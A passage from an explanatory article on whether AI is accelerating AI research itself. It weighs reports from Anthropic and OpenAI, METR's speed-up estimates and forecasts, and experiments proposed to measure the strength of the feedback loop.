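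A loop could also mainly make AI better at AI research. A program can quickly check whether a change makes training faster, but not whether it makes an AI system a better manager. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, skills outside AI research don't affect the loop at all. AI could therefore improve very fast at software and mathematics but much more slowly at other things. Cunningham and colleagues add that the extra progress might still spread to those other abilities, for example if AI found a way for AI systems to keep learning after release.

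### What AI companies report

Most of the evidence about AI research comes from the companies that sell AI. Anthropic says its engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, since an engineer with an AI assistant may write longer programs. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. This comparison is a better measure of progress, because choosing the next experiment is one of the harder parts of research to automate.

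OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1 per cent, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. The increase shows that OpenAI expects the models to be useful, but it doesn't show how much they have discovered. If research effort has grown this fast and software progress hasn't sped up to match, r would be lower than the older figures suggest.

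In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, found no sustained twofold acceleration. These findings are compatible, because if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to do half of the work.

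METR's October estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic had a wide range. Faster progress also wouldn't prove that AI caused it, because a company can speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people. Naam interprets OpenAI's figures to mean that gains on tests are not yet producing equal gains in research.

Forecasters were cautious before most of these reports appeared. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) how likely effective compute was to grow three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at about 60 per cent. The two forecasts are about different events, because an AI could build a successor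 without making progress three times as fast.

Companies could learn much more about the strength of the loop than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a company randomly gives some research teams more people and others more computing power. That would be expensive, so they also suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.
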